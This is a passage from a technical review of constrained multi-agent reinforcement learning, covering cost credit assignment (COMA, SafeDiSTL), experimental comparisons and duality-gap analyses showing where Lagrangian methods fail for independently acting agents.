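Co2PO's extra reward came with much less safety during training. MAPPO-Lagrangian met the limit from the first evaluation, after 16,000 steps, and none of its test episodes on these tasks exceeded it. Co2PO first met the limit after 1.6 to 2.8 million of its 3 million steps, and between 29% and 45% of its test episodes exceeded it. Patel and Truong present the early violations as deliberate exploration. Their multiplier also starts at only 0.1 and has a learning rate of 0.0005, so a weak early penalty would explain some of the violations and some of the fast early progress, whether or not the agents exchanged messages.

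Co2PO's policy learning rate was more than five times as high as MAPPO-Lagrangian's, which makes their results harder to compare. When Patel and Truong removed Co2PO's blackboard on two running tasks, its best return within the cost limit fell from 2,054 to 1,907 on the first and from 1,468 to 1,365 on the second. MAPPO-Lagrangian's returns were 1,904 and 1,374, so the blackboard's messages seem to account for most of Co2PO's gain. The messages can also do harm. When Patel and Truong kept them but stopped training the risk predictor, the return on the second task fell to 566 and the final cost rose above the limit.

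The three navigation tasks provide little evidence about either method. In one, no algorithm incurred any cost, and HAPPO, which ignores costs, earned the most reward. In the other two, every algorithm exceeded the cost limit in every test episode.

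## Dividing a shared cost among the agents

Equal penalties for a shared cost can leave a team stuck, as in the earlier example of three robots steering one load around an obstacle. Zheng and colleagues trained a team for this task with equal shares of the cost, and the robots mostly learned to stay safe by not delivering the load. With one obstacle on the course, the load avoided it in 74.4% of test episodes but reached the goal in only 0.5%.

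Penalizing all the robots equally makes their learning noisier but doesn't push them in the wrong direction on average. Suppose only robot A's action affects the cost in some state. The cost is 1 if A pushes forward and 0 if it pushes sideways, and A does each half the time. When A pushes forward, all three robots have a cost advantage of $+0.5$, so B and C become less likely to repeat whatever they just did. When A pushes sideways, all three have $-0.5$, and B and C become more likely to repeat it. Because B and C act independently of A, these changes cancel over many samples. In a limited batch they don't cancel completely, so B and C drift at random. Each robot's signal gets noisier as more of its teammates explore at the same time.

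### Counterfactual credit

One way to reduce this noise is to ask how the outcome would have changed if a single agent had acted differently. An older technique, difference rewards, compares the team's reward with the reward it would have received if agent $i$ had taken some default action. This usually requires an extra simulation for each agent, and it is often unclear what the default action should be. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the default action with the average over the agent's own policy, and the simulation with a critic that all agents share during training. Their method is called COMA. Applied to cost, its advantage is

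$$A_C^i(s,\mathbf a)=Q_C(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_{b}\pi^i(b|s)\,Q_C(s,\mathbf a^{-i},b)$$

where $\mathbf a^{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, which stay as they were. In the example above, changing B's action makes no difference to the cost, so B's cost advantage is zero in every sample. A's is still $+0.5$ or $-0.5$.

The subtracted term, called the counterfactual baseline, doesn't change the expected update. It depends on the other agents' actions but not on agent $i$'s, so its contribution to agent $i$'s gradient is

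$$\sum_b \nabla\pi^i(b|s)\times\text{baseline}=\text{baseline}\times\nabla\sum_b\pi^i(b|s)=\text{baseline}\times\nabla 1=0$$

COMA therefore has the same expected gradient as equal penalties, with less noise.

This also means that COMA doesn't determine who is to blame. The reckless driver A enters the junction with probability 0.5, and the timid driver B enters with probability 0.02. When they crash, the cost is 1. A's baseline is 0.5, so its cost advantage is 0.5. B's baseline is 0.02, so its cost advantage is 0.98. B gets the larger penalty because entering was unusual for it. The two advantages add up to 1.48, so they are not shares of the collision's cost either.

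A critic with one output for every joint action would be far too large, because five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. COMA's critic instead takes the other agents' actions as input, so it needs only ten outputs, one for each of agent $i$'s actions. Foerster and colleagues tested the method on four StarCraft battle scenarios, with 35 training runs for each. COMA won 4 to 10 percentage points more battles than a version with a similar critic but the ordinary baseline $V(s)$.

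Those battles had no cost limits, and cost is probably harder for this kind of critic to learn. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) links the accuracy of the baseline to how well the critic has learned the values of actions that the agent didn't take. A fairly safe team rarely produces violations, so the critic has few to learn from. COMA also computes its baseline by summing over a list of actions, but a robot can push with any strength in any direction, so its actions can't all be listed. For such actions, Foerster and colleagues suggest estimating the baseline from random samples, or choosing forms of policy and critic that give an exact formula for it.

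Kushwaha and colleagues list credit assignment for safety as a research direction, and some methods still divide only the reward. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks, and each gets credit for the coverage that the team would lose without it. For the constraint, each agent updates a multiplier from what it observes, but the method then averages these multipliers so that the whole team optimises the same objective. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) divides a joint penalty among robots that were trained separately and cause unwanted side effects when they work in the same place. Once each robot has its own share, it can compute its policy separately.

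### Counting agents instead of identifying them

In a large fleet, often all that matters is how many agents are in each place, not which ones. *Research Statement* (Kumar, 2025) describes a fleet of 8,000 taxis in Singapore, with the city divided into 81 zones. If demand and congestion depend only on the number of taxis in each zone, 81 counts can replace 8,000 positions.

Counts also simplify credit assignment. If 24 ships enter a zone with a capacity of 20, and the cost is the number of ships over capacity, removing any one of them lowers the cost from 4 to 3. A program can calculate this difference once and use it as the penalty for each of the 24 ships, while ships in other zones get no penalty. But if the cost is 1 whenever the zone is over capacity, removing one ship still leaves 23, so the cost stays at 1 and no ship gets a penalty. COMA has the same problem because it also changes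 one agent's action at a time.

Ling, Singh and colleagues study constraints in this count-based setting in *Constrained multiagent reinforcement learning for large agent population* (2023). They find that standard Lagrangian methods do poorly because these methods don't identify the agents that contribute most to a violation. Their alternative builds on fictitious play, a procedure from game theory in which each player responds to how the others have behaved so far. *Reinforcement learning for sequential decision making with constraints* (Ling, 2023) describes the method as assigning credit for the constraints as well as for the main objective. Ling and colleagues tested it on ship traffic and vehicle routing, and report few violations and much faster learning than with earlier methods.

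Whether the robots' load hits the obstacle depends on the load's exact position and where each robot pushes, so two teams with identical counts can have different outcomes.

### How SafeDiSTL measures a violation

Zheng and colleagues' method, SafeDiSTL, works out each agent's influence from the physics of the task. It starts with a rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for describing how measured quantities change over time. STL has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In the transport task, the rule is that the load always keeps clear of every obstacle.

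A program can score a recorded episode against such a rule. The score, called robustness, is the margin by which the episode kept or broke the rule. For an "always" rule, it is the smallest margin at any time:

$$\rho=\min_t\,\min_j\, g_j(s_{t+1})$$

Here $g_j$ is the distance between the load and obstacle $j$, minus a required clearance of 2 cm. If the closest the load comes to an obstacle is 7 cm, the robustness is 0.05. If the closest it comes is 1 cm, the robustness is $-0.01$ and the episode's cost is 0.01. An episode with positive robustness has zero cost.

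SafeDiSTL spreads this cost over time by adding each increase in the worst violation so far, an idea from earlier work on limits that hold at every step. If the violations over five steps are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the cost increments are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0, which add up to 0.4, the worst violation of the episode. The cost is not discounted, so a late collision counts as much as an early one.

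Under this rule, duration doesn't affect the cost. A load that scrapes along an obstacle for a minute incurs no more cost than one that touches it once to the same depth, and after a bad collision the team has no reason to avoid smaller ones. This makes sense if any contact ruins the load, but less sense for an overcrowded road, where each extra hour of congestion does more harm.

### From influence to individual charges

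Next, SafeDiSTL estimates how strongly each agent's action influenced the episode's robustness. Agent $i$'s sensitivity at step $t$ is

$$z^i_t=\left\|\frac{\partial(-\tilde\rho)}{\partial a^i_t}\right\|$$

The program differentiates through the simulator. It keeps all the other recorded actions the same and calculates how a slightly different push at step $t$ would have changed the next state, how that would have changed the state after it, and so on to the end of the episode.

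The symbol $\tilde\rho$ stands for a smoothed version of the robustness. An exact minimum depends on a single moment, so its derivative would ignore every other near miss. Zheng and colleagues use

$$\tilde\rho=-\frac1\beta\,\log\sum_{t,j}\exp\big(-\beta\,g_j(s_{t+1})\big)$$

With margins of 0.1 and 0.2 and $\beta=10$, the smaller margin gets 73% of the derivative and the larger one 27%. The smoothed minimum only supplies derivatives, while the cost still comes from the exact minimum.

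At each step, the program divides every agent's sensitivity by the team's total to get a weight $w^i_t$, and then charges each of the $n$ agents

$$c^i_t=n\,\Delta c_t\,w^i_t$$

where $\Delta c_t$ is the cost increment. If all the sensitivities are practically zero, the agents get equal weights. For the increment of 0.3 in the example, suppose the three robots have weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Their charges are $3\times0.3\times0.6=0.54$ for the first and 0.18 for each of the others. The mean charge is 0.3, the same as the increment.

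The program estimates a separate cost advantage $A_C^i$ for each agent from that agent's charges. Each agent then learns from $A_R-\lambda A_C^i$ with the PPO clip. The program still updates the multiplier $\lambda$ from the undivided team cost, so changing the weights can't mask a violation. Sensitivities and charges are needed only during training.

### Results in transport, navigation and traffic

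Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and ordinary MAPPO, which ignores the cost. They trained every method with six random seeds and the same number of simulation steps.

In the transport task, three robots push a square package past one, two or three obstacles. In the navigation task, four robots travel through narrow openings in two barriers. They must stay close enough together to form a connected radio network with no link longer than 3.325 metres, slightly less than their radio range. The table gives percentages of test episodes, and "both" means the team reached the goal without any violation.

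| Task | Outcome | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, 1 obstacle | Goal reached | 75.7 | 0.0 | 33.9 | 42.2 |
| | No violation | 10.4 | 9.1 | 33.4 | 82.0 |
| | Both | 8.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 35.6 |
| Transport, 2 obstacles | Goal reached | 38.6 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 23.8 |
| | No violation | 4.5 | 8.0 | 22.8 | 55.4 |
| | Both | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 16.2 |
| Transport, 3 obstacles | Goal reached | 17.9 | 0.0 | 17.1 | 13.1 |
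| | No violation | 2.6 | 7.5 | 21.2 | 17.4 |
| | Both | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Navigation | Goal reached | 51.2 | 11.9 | 53.0 | 71.9 |
| | No violation | 0.9 | 31.3 | 56.6 | 54.7 |
| | Both | 0.8 | 4.4 | 32.8 | 43.9 |

SafeDiSTL has the highest rate of safe success in all four settings. With one obstacle, its lead is large compared with the standard deviation between seeds, which was 9.6 points for SafeDiSTL and 3.7 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three obstacles, its lead of 1.3 points is smaller than its standard deviation of 2.3. A safe success rate of 3.5% would also be of little use in a warehouse.

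MAPPO delivered the load more often than SafeDiSTL in all three transport settings, and MAPPO-Lagrangian did so with two and three obstacles. MAPPO-Lagrangian also had slightly more episodes without a violation in the three-obstacle and navigation settings. In navigation, SafeDiSTL reached the goal more often than MAPPO. Zheng and colleagues explain that robots that stay close together are less likely to bump into the barriers. MAPPO still earned the highest average reward in navigation.

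MACPO's transport results look more like a failure to learn than a poor compromise between safety and reward. The team never delivered the load and broke the rule in more than 90% of episodes.

The traffic task has six outer regions whose vehicles must all pass through a shared core. Each region's controller sets how much of its traffic may enter the core, where traffic slows badly when there are more than about 8,786 vehicles. The next table gives results as percentages of MAPPO's.

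| Traffic measure | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed trips | 47.6 | 42.5 | 71.4 |
| Vehicle-hours in the core | 9.1 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Vehicle-hours in the whole network | 105.3 | 105.8 | 102.9 |
| Time above the core's limit | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

SafeDiSTL completed 50% more trips than MACPO and 68% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but MACPO was the only method that never exceeded the limit. All three relieved the core mainly by keeping vehicles waiting outside it, so total time spent in the network rose slightly.

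### Does dividing the cost explain the gain?

SafeDiSTL and the constrained baselines differ in more than how they divide the cost. SafeDiSTL was trained on increases in the worst violation rather than on the violation at every step, as the baselines were. The baselines also trained a separate policy network for each agent, while SafeDiSTL trained one network for the whole team on every agent's data. SafeDiSTL's multiplier is also the only one that carries over between rounds.

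The best evidence comes from tests in which Zheng and colleagues kept SafeDiSTL's cost function but divided the cost equally among the agents. They again tried both a fixed learning rate and Adam for the multiplier.

| Measure | Equal shares, fixed rate | Equal shares, Adam | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success, 1 obstacle (%) | 0.2 | 5.6 | 35.6 |
| Safe success, 2 obstacles (%) | 0.2 | 4.1 | 16.2 |
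| Safe success, 3 obstacles (%) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Safe success, navigation (%) | 2.6 | 0.4 | 43.9 |
| Completed trips (% of MAPPO) | 78.6 | 100.2 | 71.4 |
| Time above the core's limit (% of MAPPO) | 0.5 | 100.0 | 0.3 |

Dividing the cost by influence clearly helped in transport and navigation. With three obstacles, however, the versions with equal shares avoided violations in 62% and 71% of episodes, compared with 17% for SafeDiSTL. SafeDiSTL made a few more deliveries but had many more collisions.

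In traffic, the version with equal shares and a fixed rate completed more trips than SafeDiSTL and spent almost as little time above the limit. It beat MACPO by 65% and MAPPO-Lagrangian by 85%, so SafeDiSTL's advantage over both in traffic must come from something other than unequal shares, such as its cost function or shared network. Equal shares are probably close to the right ones here, because a vehicle takes up the same space in the core whichever region it comes from.

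Equal penalties alone don't explain why the load stalled. MAPPO-Lagrangian also penalises all agents for the same shared cost, yet it delivered the load in 33.9% of episodes with one obstacle, compared with 0.5% for SafeDiSTL's equal-share version with a fixed rate. In navigation, MAPPO-Lagrangian's safe success rate was 32.8%, compared with 2.6% for that version. Equal penalties seem to make a team stall in combination with other parts of SafeDiSTL's design.

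Zheng and colleagues didn't test unequal shares with a cost at every step, so it's unclear whether the division helps without the new cost function. They also didn't compare SafeDiSTL with a COMA-style cost critic or with IsCPO, which was designed for shared costs. The results therefore support dividing the cost in tasks where agents' influence differs, but they don't show that sensitivities are the best way to do it.

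### Influence is not the same as blame

COMA reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, but SafeDiSTL's weights do change it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the total cost doesn't make the gradient unbiased. If the weights in the example stayed fixed at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the first robot would learn as if its multiplier were $1.8\lambda$, and the others as if theirs were $0.6\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, the first robot would give up 1.2 units of reward to lower the team's cost by 1, while another robot would not give up 0.8 for the same reduction, so the team would lose more reward than necessary for its level of safety.

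The weights also measure the size of an agent's influence but not its direction. If one robot pushes the load towards the obstacle and another pushes equally hard away from it, both get the same charge. This doesn't necessarily discourage the second robot from helping. If pushing away reduces the violation, its charge will tend to be lower when it pushes than when it doesn't, and its cost advantage will reflect that.

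A more serious problem arises when an agent can reduce its own influence. Suppose a robot is holding the load back from an obstacle. It has half the team's influence and keeps the cost increment at 0.1, so its charge is $3\times0.1\times0.5=0.15$. If it lets go, the increment rises to 0.3, but the robot no longer influences the load, so its charge falls to zero. The robot therefore has an incentive to let go, although this triples the team's cost. In the transport task, the reward includes terms for approaching the load and jointly pushing it, which should counteract this incentive.

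A robot can also avoid its share of the cost by acting early. SafeDiSTL only uses the weights from time steps at which the worst violation grows. If a robot shoves the load towards an obstacle and then moves away, it has little influence by the time of the collision, and the robots still touching the load receive most of the cost. The cost advantage passes each agent's share back only to that agent's own earlier actions.

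The weights also depend on the units of each agent's controls. If one robot's controls run from 0 to 100 and another's from 0 to 1, the same physical push gives the first robot a sensitivity 100 times smaller. The agents in each test had identical controls, so this didn't matter there, but it would matter in a team of different machines.

Finally, SafeDiSTL needs a differentiable simulator, which is hard to build when objects make and break contact. Zheng and colleagues used smooth contact forces in their simulations and haven't tested the method on real robots. For other simulators, they suggest changing each action slightly and rerunning the episode. This may take less computation than it sounds, because the weights only matter at steps where the worst violation grows. With three robots and two control values each, every such step needs six reruns if the simulator can restart from that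 step and repeat the same random disturbances.

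## Why Lagrange multipliers can fail for a team

Lag, noise and a badly divided cost can all disrupt a Lagrangian method, and better settings can reduce all three. In a team, there may also be no set of multipliers for which the team's best response is the policy we want, and tuning doesn't fix that. Under mild conditions a single agent doesn't have this problem, and the reason it doesn't also explains why a team can.

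### Why one agent has no duality gap

The occupation measure of a policy records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes these numbers add up to 1. Expected reward and expected cost are then simple weighted sums:

$$J_R(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a),\qquad J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,C(s,a)$$

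Reward and cost are both linear in $\rho$, so if one policy's measure is halfway between the measures of two others, its reward and cost are halfway between theirs too. Reward and cost aren't linear in the action probabilities, because changing an action now also changes which states come later.

The measures that a single agent can achieve form a convex set, so any mixture of two achievable measures is also achievable. Suppose one policy spends 80% of its discounted time in a certain state and always turns left there, while another spends 20% of its discounted time in that state and always turns right. An equal mixture of their measures puts 0.4 on turning left in that state and 0.1 on turning right. The agent achieves this mixture by turning left there with probability $0.4/0.5=0.8$ and calculating its action probabilities in every other state the same way.

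*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses these two facts to prove strong duality for one agent, meaning that the duality gap is zero. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). It treats the best achievable reward as a function of the limit. For any two limits, the agent can achieve the measure halfway between the measures of the best policies, which respects the halfway limit and earns the average of the two rewards. The curve of best rewards therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points.

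In the earlier example with a fast and a slow route, the best reward under a limit $d$ between 0 and 1 is $4+6d$, and the slope, 6, is the correct multiplier. With this multiplier, the two routes have the same penalized reward, as does every random mixture of them, including the one that meets the limit exactly.

Restricting the agent to a neural network does some harm, but little if the network is accurate. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network's action probabilities differ from the desired ones by at most $\epsilon$ in total in every state, the occupation measures differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, this bound is 0.1, while the largest possible difference is 2.

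### Independent agents leave holes in the set

A team that could choose its joint action as one unit would be a single agent with a large set of actions, and the result above would apply. Agents that draw their actions independently are restricted to product policies. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, express this restriction as a condition on the occupation measure. For two agents it is

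$$\rho(s,a^1,a^2)\,\rho(s)=\rho(s,a^1)\,\rho(s,a^2)$$

where a missing action means a sum over that action. The condition is quadratic, and a mixture of two measures that satisfy it usually doesn't. Suppose there is only one state. If both agents always play A, the condition holds, and it also holds if both always play B. Halfway between these two policies, the agents play A together half the time and B together half the time. For the combination of two As, the left side is then $1/2$ and the right side is $1/4$.

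Without cost limits, the hole doesn't matter. A cooperative team always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, so independent agents can follow it without coordinating their random draws. With cost limits but only one agent, the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The constrained team problem belongs to the general class of problems with linear and quadratic equality constraints, for which Chen and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm. This doesn't prove that the team problem is hard, but neither easier case provides a method for solving it.

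### A matching game

A made-up game shows how the hole affects a multiplier method. Two agents each choose A or B once, and the team earns 1 if they match. Agent 1 may play A at most half the time, and agent 2 may play B at most half the time. In the usual notation, agent 1 has a cost of 1 for playing A, agent 2 has a cost of 1 for playing B, and the cost limits are $d^1=d^2=0.5$. These costs have the form that Gu and colleagues assume, since each depends only on the agent's own action.

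If the agents see the same coin flip, they both play A on heads and B on tails. They always match, so they earn 1, and both meet their limits exactly.

Now let them act independently, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play A. Their expected reward is

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=\tfrac12+2\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big(q-\tfrac12\big)$$

The limits require $p\le\frac12$ and $q\ge\frac12$, so the last product can't be positive. Independent agents therefore earn at most $1/2$.

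With multipliers $\lambda^1$ and $\lambda^2$, playing A together is worth $1-\frac12\lambda^1+\frac12\lambda^2$, and playing B together is worth $1+\frac12\lambda^1-\frac12\lambda^2$. These values average 1, so the better one is at least 1 whatever the multipliers are. If the multipliers are equal and no larger than 1, both values are exactly 1 and no mismatch is worth more. The multiplier method therefore gives a value of 1. The best feasible value is $1/2$, so the duality gap is $1/2$.

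Suppose the team finds its best policy for the current multipliers in every round, and each multiplier then moves by 0.1 times the excess. Starting from zero, with the tie in the first round going to A, this gives:

| Round | λ¹, λ² | Value of A together | Value of B together | Team plays | e¹, e² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | A together | +0.5, −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.05, 0 | 0.975 | 1.025 | B together | −0.5, +0.5 |
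| 3 | 0, 0.05 | 1.025 | 0.975 | A together | +0.5, −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.05, 0 | 0.975 | 1.025 | B together | −0.5, +0.5 |

The cycle repeats forever. The policy in each round breaks one agent's limit, but averaged over any two successive rounds, the policies meet both limits and earn a reward of 1. A smaller learning rate makes the multipliers swing less but leaves the policies unchanged. An algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, such as MAPPO-Lagrangian, wouldn't switch between the two policies in a single round, but the penalised reward still peaks at the same two policies.

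With one agent, the correct multiplier makes two policies tie, and every mixture of them ties as well. In this example, playing A together and playing B together tie at equal multipliers, but two agents who each pick A or B independently with equal probability mismatch half the time. This policy, $p=q=\frac12$, has a value of only $1/2$ at equal multipliers, so the method never selects it, even though no team of independent agents can do better within the limits.

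### What the gap measures

Chen and colleagues prove that the duality gap is positive exactly when every optimal coordinated policy requires the agents to correlate their random draws. Their argument also shows that the gap equals the best feasible reward with coordination minus the best feasible reward without it. For fixed multipliers, the penalised problem is an ordinary cooperative problem, so it has a deterministic solution, and allowing coordination wouldn't raise its value. The multiplier method therefore computes the same value for independent agents as for a coordinated team. Strong duality holds for a coordinated team, so this value is the best feasible reward with coordination, even when the agents act independently.

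Many teams would gain nothing from a shared source of randomness. If the best unconstrained policy already meets the limits, it can be deterministic and the duality gap is zero. The gap is also zero if only one agent has to randomise, since there is no other agent's random choice to correlate with. Two robots that must sometimes swap roles together may have a gap without shared randomness, because their random choices must be correlated.

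In Chen and colleagues' example, two agents repeatedly choose 0 or 1 in a single state, with $\gamma=\frac12$ and a reward of 1 whenever they match. The example sets minimum safety scores, which can be rewritten as limits on two costs. The first cost is 1 at every step where the agents don't both play 0, and the second is 1 at every step where they don't both play 1. Each cost has a limit of $d=1.875$ out of a possible total of 2, so each matching combination must come up at least one time in sixteen. The best product policy has each agent play 0 with probability $\frac14$, or each with probability $\frac34$, and earns $\frac54$. A coordinated team earns 2, so the gap is $\frac34$.

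When run on this example, the multiplier method alternated between both agents always playing 0 and both always playing 1. Each policy breaks one of the limits.

### A bound that includes the gap

Chen and colleagues also work out what the multiplier method can guarantee in general. In their version the team solves the penalised problem almost exactly in each round, every multiplier $\lambda_k$ has a cap $\lambda_k^{\max}$, and the final output is the policy from one of the $T$ rounds, chosen at random. The expected reward falls short of the best product policy's by at most a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. For the excess costs they state

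$$\sum_k\lambda_k^{\max}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,e_k)\big]\;\le\;\frac{c}{\sqrt T}+2\Delta$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\Delta$ is the duality gap. More training removes the first term but not the second.

The paper's own example contradicts this inequality. In the example, every round breaks one limit by exactly $\frac18$. If both agents choose 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, both limits are met with $\frac38$ to spare, and the paper's formula for the caps gives about 14.7. The left side of the inequality is therefore about $14.7/8=1.83$ however long training lasts, while $2\Delta$ is 1.5.

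The error is in the last step of the proof. The argument compares the method's multipliers with a fixed set of reference multipliers, but the last step chooses a new reference in each round, depending on which limits that round has broken. With a fixed reference, the argument bounds only how far the cost, averaged over all rounds, exceeds the limits. This is a weaker guarantee, since in both games above the average meets every limit but no individual round does. The multiplier method can still end with an unsafe policy, and the problem is worse than the original proof implied, because the gap doesn't limit the final policy's violation to $2\Delta$.

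### A method without multipliers

To avoid the duality gap, Chen and colleagues propose a method that never adds reward and cost together. In each round, the program checks the limits in random order. If it finds one that the team exceeds by more than a set tolerance, every agent takes a step to reduce that cost. If no limit is exceeded by that much, every agent takes a step to raise the reward. Each agent changes only its own policy, multiplying the probability of each action $a^i$ by $\exp(\alpha Q^i)$ and rescaling, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $Q^i$ is the value of $a^i$ averaged over the other agents' current policies.

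Because all agents move at once, the sum of their separate advantages may misjudge the joint action. The method's guarantee contains the worst such error, which the paper calls the advantage gap:

$$\zeta=\sup_{s,\mathbf a,\pi}\Big|A(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_i A^i(s,a^i)\Big|$$

In the doorway game used earlier to explain MACPO's decomposition, the error is 3.24 when both robots enter, so $\zeta$ is at least 3.24.

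The shortfall in reward and the excess cost are both bounded by a term that shrinks with training plus a term proportional to $\zeta/(1-\gamma)^2$. The second term can be large even when the advantage gap $\zeta$ is small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, no policy can earn more than 100, yet a gap of 0.01 adds 100 to the bound before any constant factor. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the agents' contributions are very nearly additive.

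The method can still work where its guarantee is empty. On the example with a gap of $\frac34$, Chen and colleagues prove that the multiplier method never produces a feasible policy, while this method comes close to the best product policy from suitable starting points. In their simulations, it reached feasible policies within about 2,500 rounds from all five starting points they tried. But if both agents start out equally likely to play 0 or 1, both limits hold and neither agent's choice affects the expected reward. With exact estimates, the policies then never change, and the team stays at a reward of 1 although $\frac54$ is possible.

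A second example favours the multiplier method. The reward is now 1 only when both agents play 0, and the only cost is 1 for a mismatch. The cost limit is 0.2 out of a possible 2. Always playing 0 together earns the most and causes no cost, so the multiplier method finds this policy in its first round. The method without multipliers fails if the agents' probabilities of playing 0 add up to exactly 1, for example 0.2 and 0.8. These probabilities break the limit, so the agents ignore the reward and work only on avoiding mismatches. Each moves towards what the other mostly does, and they end up at 0.5 each, mismatching half the time.

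The multiplier method is fast because Chen and colleagues give it a solver that finds the best joint policy in every round, while the other method has to improve by small independent steps. The multiplier method would escape this trap even with small steps, because it always takes the reward into account, which pushes both agents towards playing 0. The trap is also unstable, because any noise that moves the sum away from 1 grows until the agents agree.

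### Taking turns in potential games

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion about duality in a wider class of games. In a Markov potential game, the agents may have different rewards, but they share a single potential function $\Phi$. When one agent changes its policy and the others don't, its expected reward changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$. A cooperative team is the special case where $\Phi$ is the common expected reward $J_R$. A constrained Markov potential game adds limits on costs that depend on the joint action, such as collisions.

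The goal is a Nash policy, a feasible joint policy in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy within the limits. The feasible policy with the highest potential is always a Nash policy, so one way to try to find such a policy is to maximize the potential using Lagrange multipliers. However, Alatur and colleagues prove that strong duality can fail for this problem and point out that the multiplier method may return unsafe policies.

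Their alternative starts from a feasible policy and updates one agent at a time. In each round, every agent computes its best response within the limits, assuming the others' policies stay fixed. Only the agent with the largest improvement then updates its policy, and training stops when no agent can improve by more than a small amount. With its teammates' policies fixed, each agent faces a single-agent constrained problem, where the zero-gap result applies. Every intermediate policy is feasible because each update respects all the limits given the other agents' current policies.

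Finding a feasible policy to start from can take a lot of computation when there are several limits. With one limit, it is simple in principle because the team can ignore the reward and minimise the cost. This unconstrained problem has a deterministic solution that independent agents can follow.

The team may also stop too early. In Chen and colleagues' first example, playing 0 or 1 with equal probability is a Nash policy, since neither agent can raise the reward alone. Turn-taking would stop there, at a reward of 1. Learning in an unknown environment also requires many samples. If the program can query a simulator from any state, Alatur and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows with the eighth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 256. If the agents must explore safely, the bound grows with the tenth power, and doubling the length multiplies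 it by 1,024.

Turn-taking also requires agents to coordinate who learns when. *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (Feng, Dorothy and Fu, 2025) reports that a 2024 method by Jordan, Barakat and He removes this requirement. Its agents learn independently and keep their policies feasible throughout, but as with turn-taking, those policies must be feasible at the start.

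### Two claims of strong duality

Two papers appear to contradict this. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) claims strong duality for cooperative teams whose members see only part of the environment. Its agents can remember everything they have observed, whereas the policies of Chen and colleagues depend only on the current state. But the paper states that the agents randomise without common randomness. The matching game fits the paper's assumptions if the environment moves to a state without rewards or costs after the first step. Memory doesn't help in this game because the agents have nothing to remember when they choose. The two results therefore conflict, and the matching game shows that the 2023 theorem is false as stated.

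The proof relies on a minimax theorem, which allows the maximum and minimum to be swapped if the set of policies is convex. To try to make this set convex, Khan and Subramanian let each agent draw a complete policy from its own distribution before the first step. But the agents draw independently, so the set is still not convex. For example, it contains "both always play A" and "both always play B", but not the policy of tossing one shared coin to choose between them.

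Khan and Subramanian take the opposite position in a later paper, *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025). They write that independent randomisation generally produces a non-convex set of occupation measures, so strong duality may fail. They also prove that independent draws at each step can achieve everything that drawing whole policies independently in advance can, so the 2023 construction could not have fixed the problem.

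Feng and colleagues study potential games with one shared cost limit and claim strong duality under a stricter version of Slater's condition. The condition requires that each agent be able to bring the team's cost below the limit by its own actions, whatever the other agents do. A duality gap can remain even under this strong requirement.

Suppose two robots can each go to a heavy crate or a light one, and each crate takes two robots to move. Moving the heavy crate earns 1 and causes a cost of 1, moving the light crate earns $\frac12$ at no cost, and splitting up earns nothing at no cost. The limit on expected cost is $\frac12$. Either robot can prevent all cost by going to the light crate, so the condition holds. With a shared coin, the robots can move each crate half the time and earn $\frac34$ on average, which is also the value that the multiplier method computes. If they choose independently,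 they do best by each going to the heavy crate with probability 0.71, which earns only 0.54 on average.

The crate example also has the sag that a single agent's reward curve can't have. With a coin, the best reward rises with the cost budget $d$ as $\frac12+\frac12d$. Without a coin, it stays at $\frac12$ until the budget reaches $\frac49$, because robots that only occasionally try the heavy crate lose more reward by choosing different crates than they gain by moving the heavy one.

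The proof assumes that the measures over possible histories form a convex set. This is true of coordinated policies but can fail for product policies, which is how the paper defines its solutions. The mistake affects the algorithm as well as the theorem. Feng and colleagues output the policy from a randomly chosen round and claim that its expected excess cost shrinks towards zero with more training. In the crate game, a team that finds its best policy for each multiplier moves the heavy crate in about half the rounds and the light one in the rest. The chosen policy then has about an even chance of being "always the heavy crate", whose cost is twice the limit.

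### A shared coin, clock or multiplier

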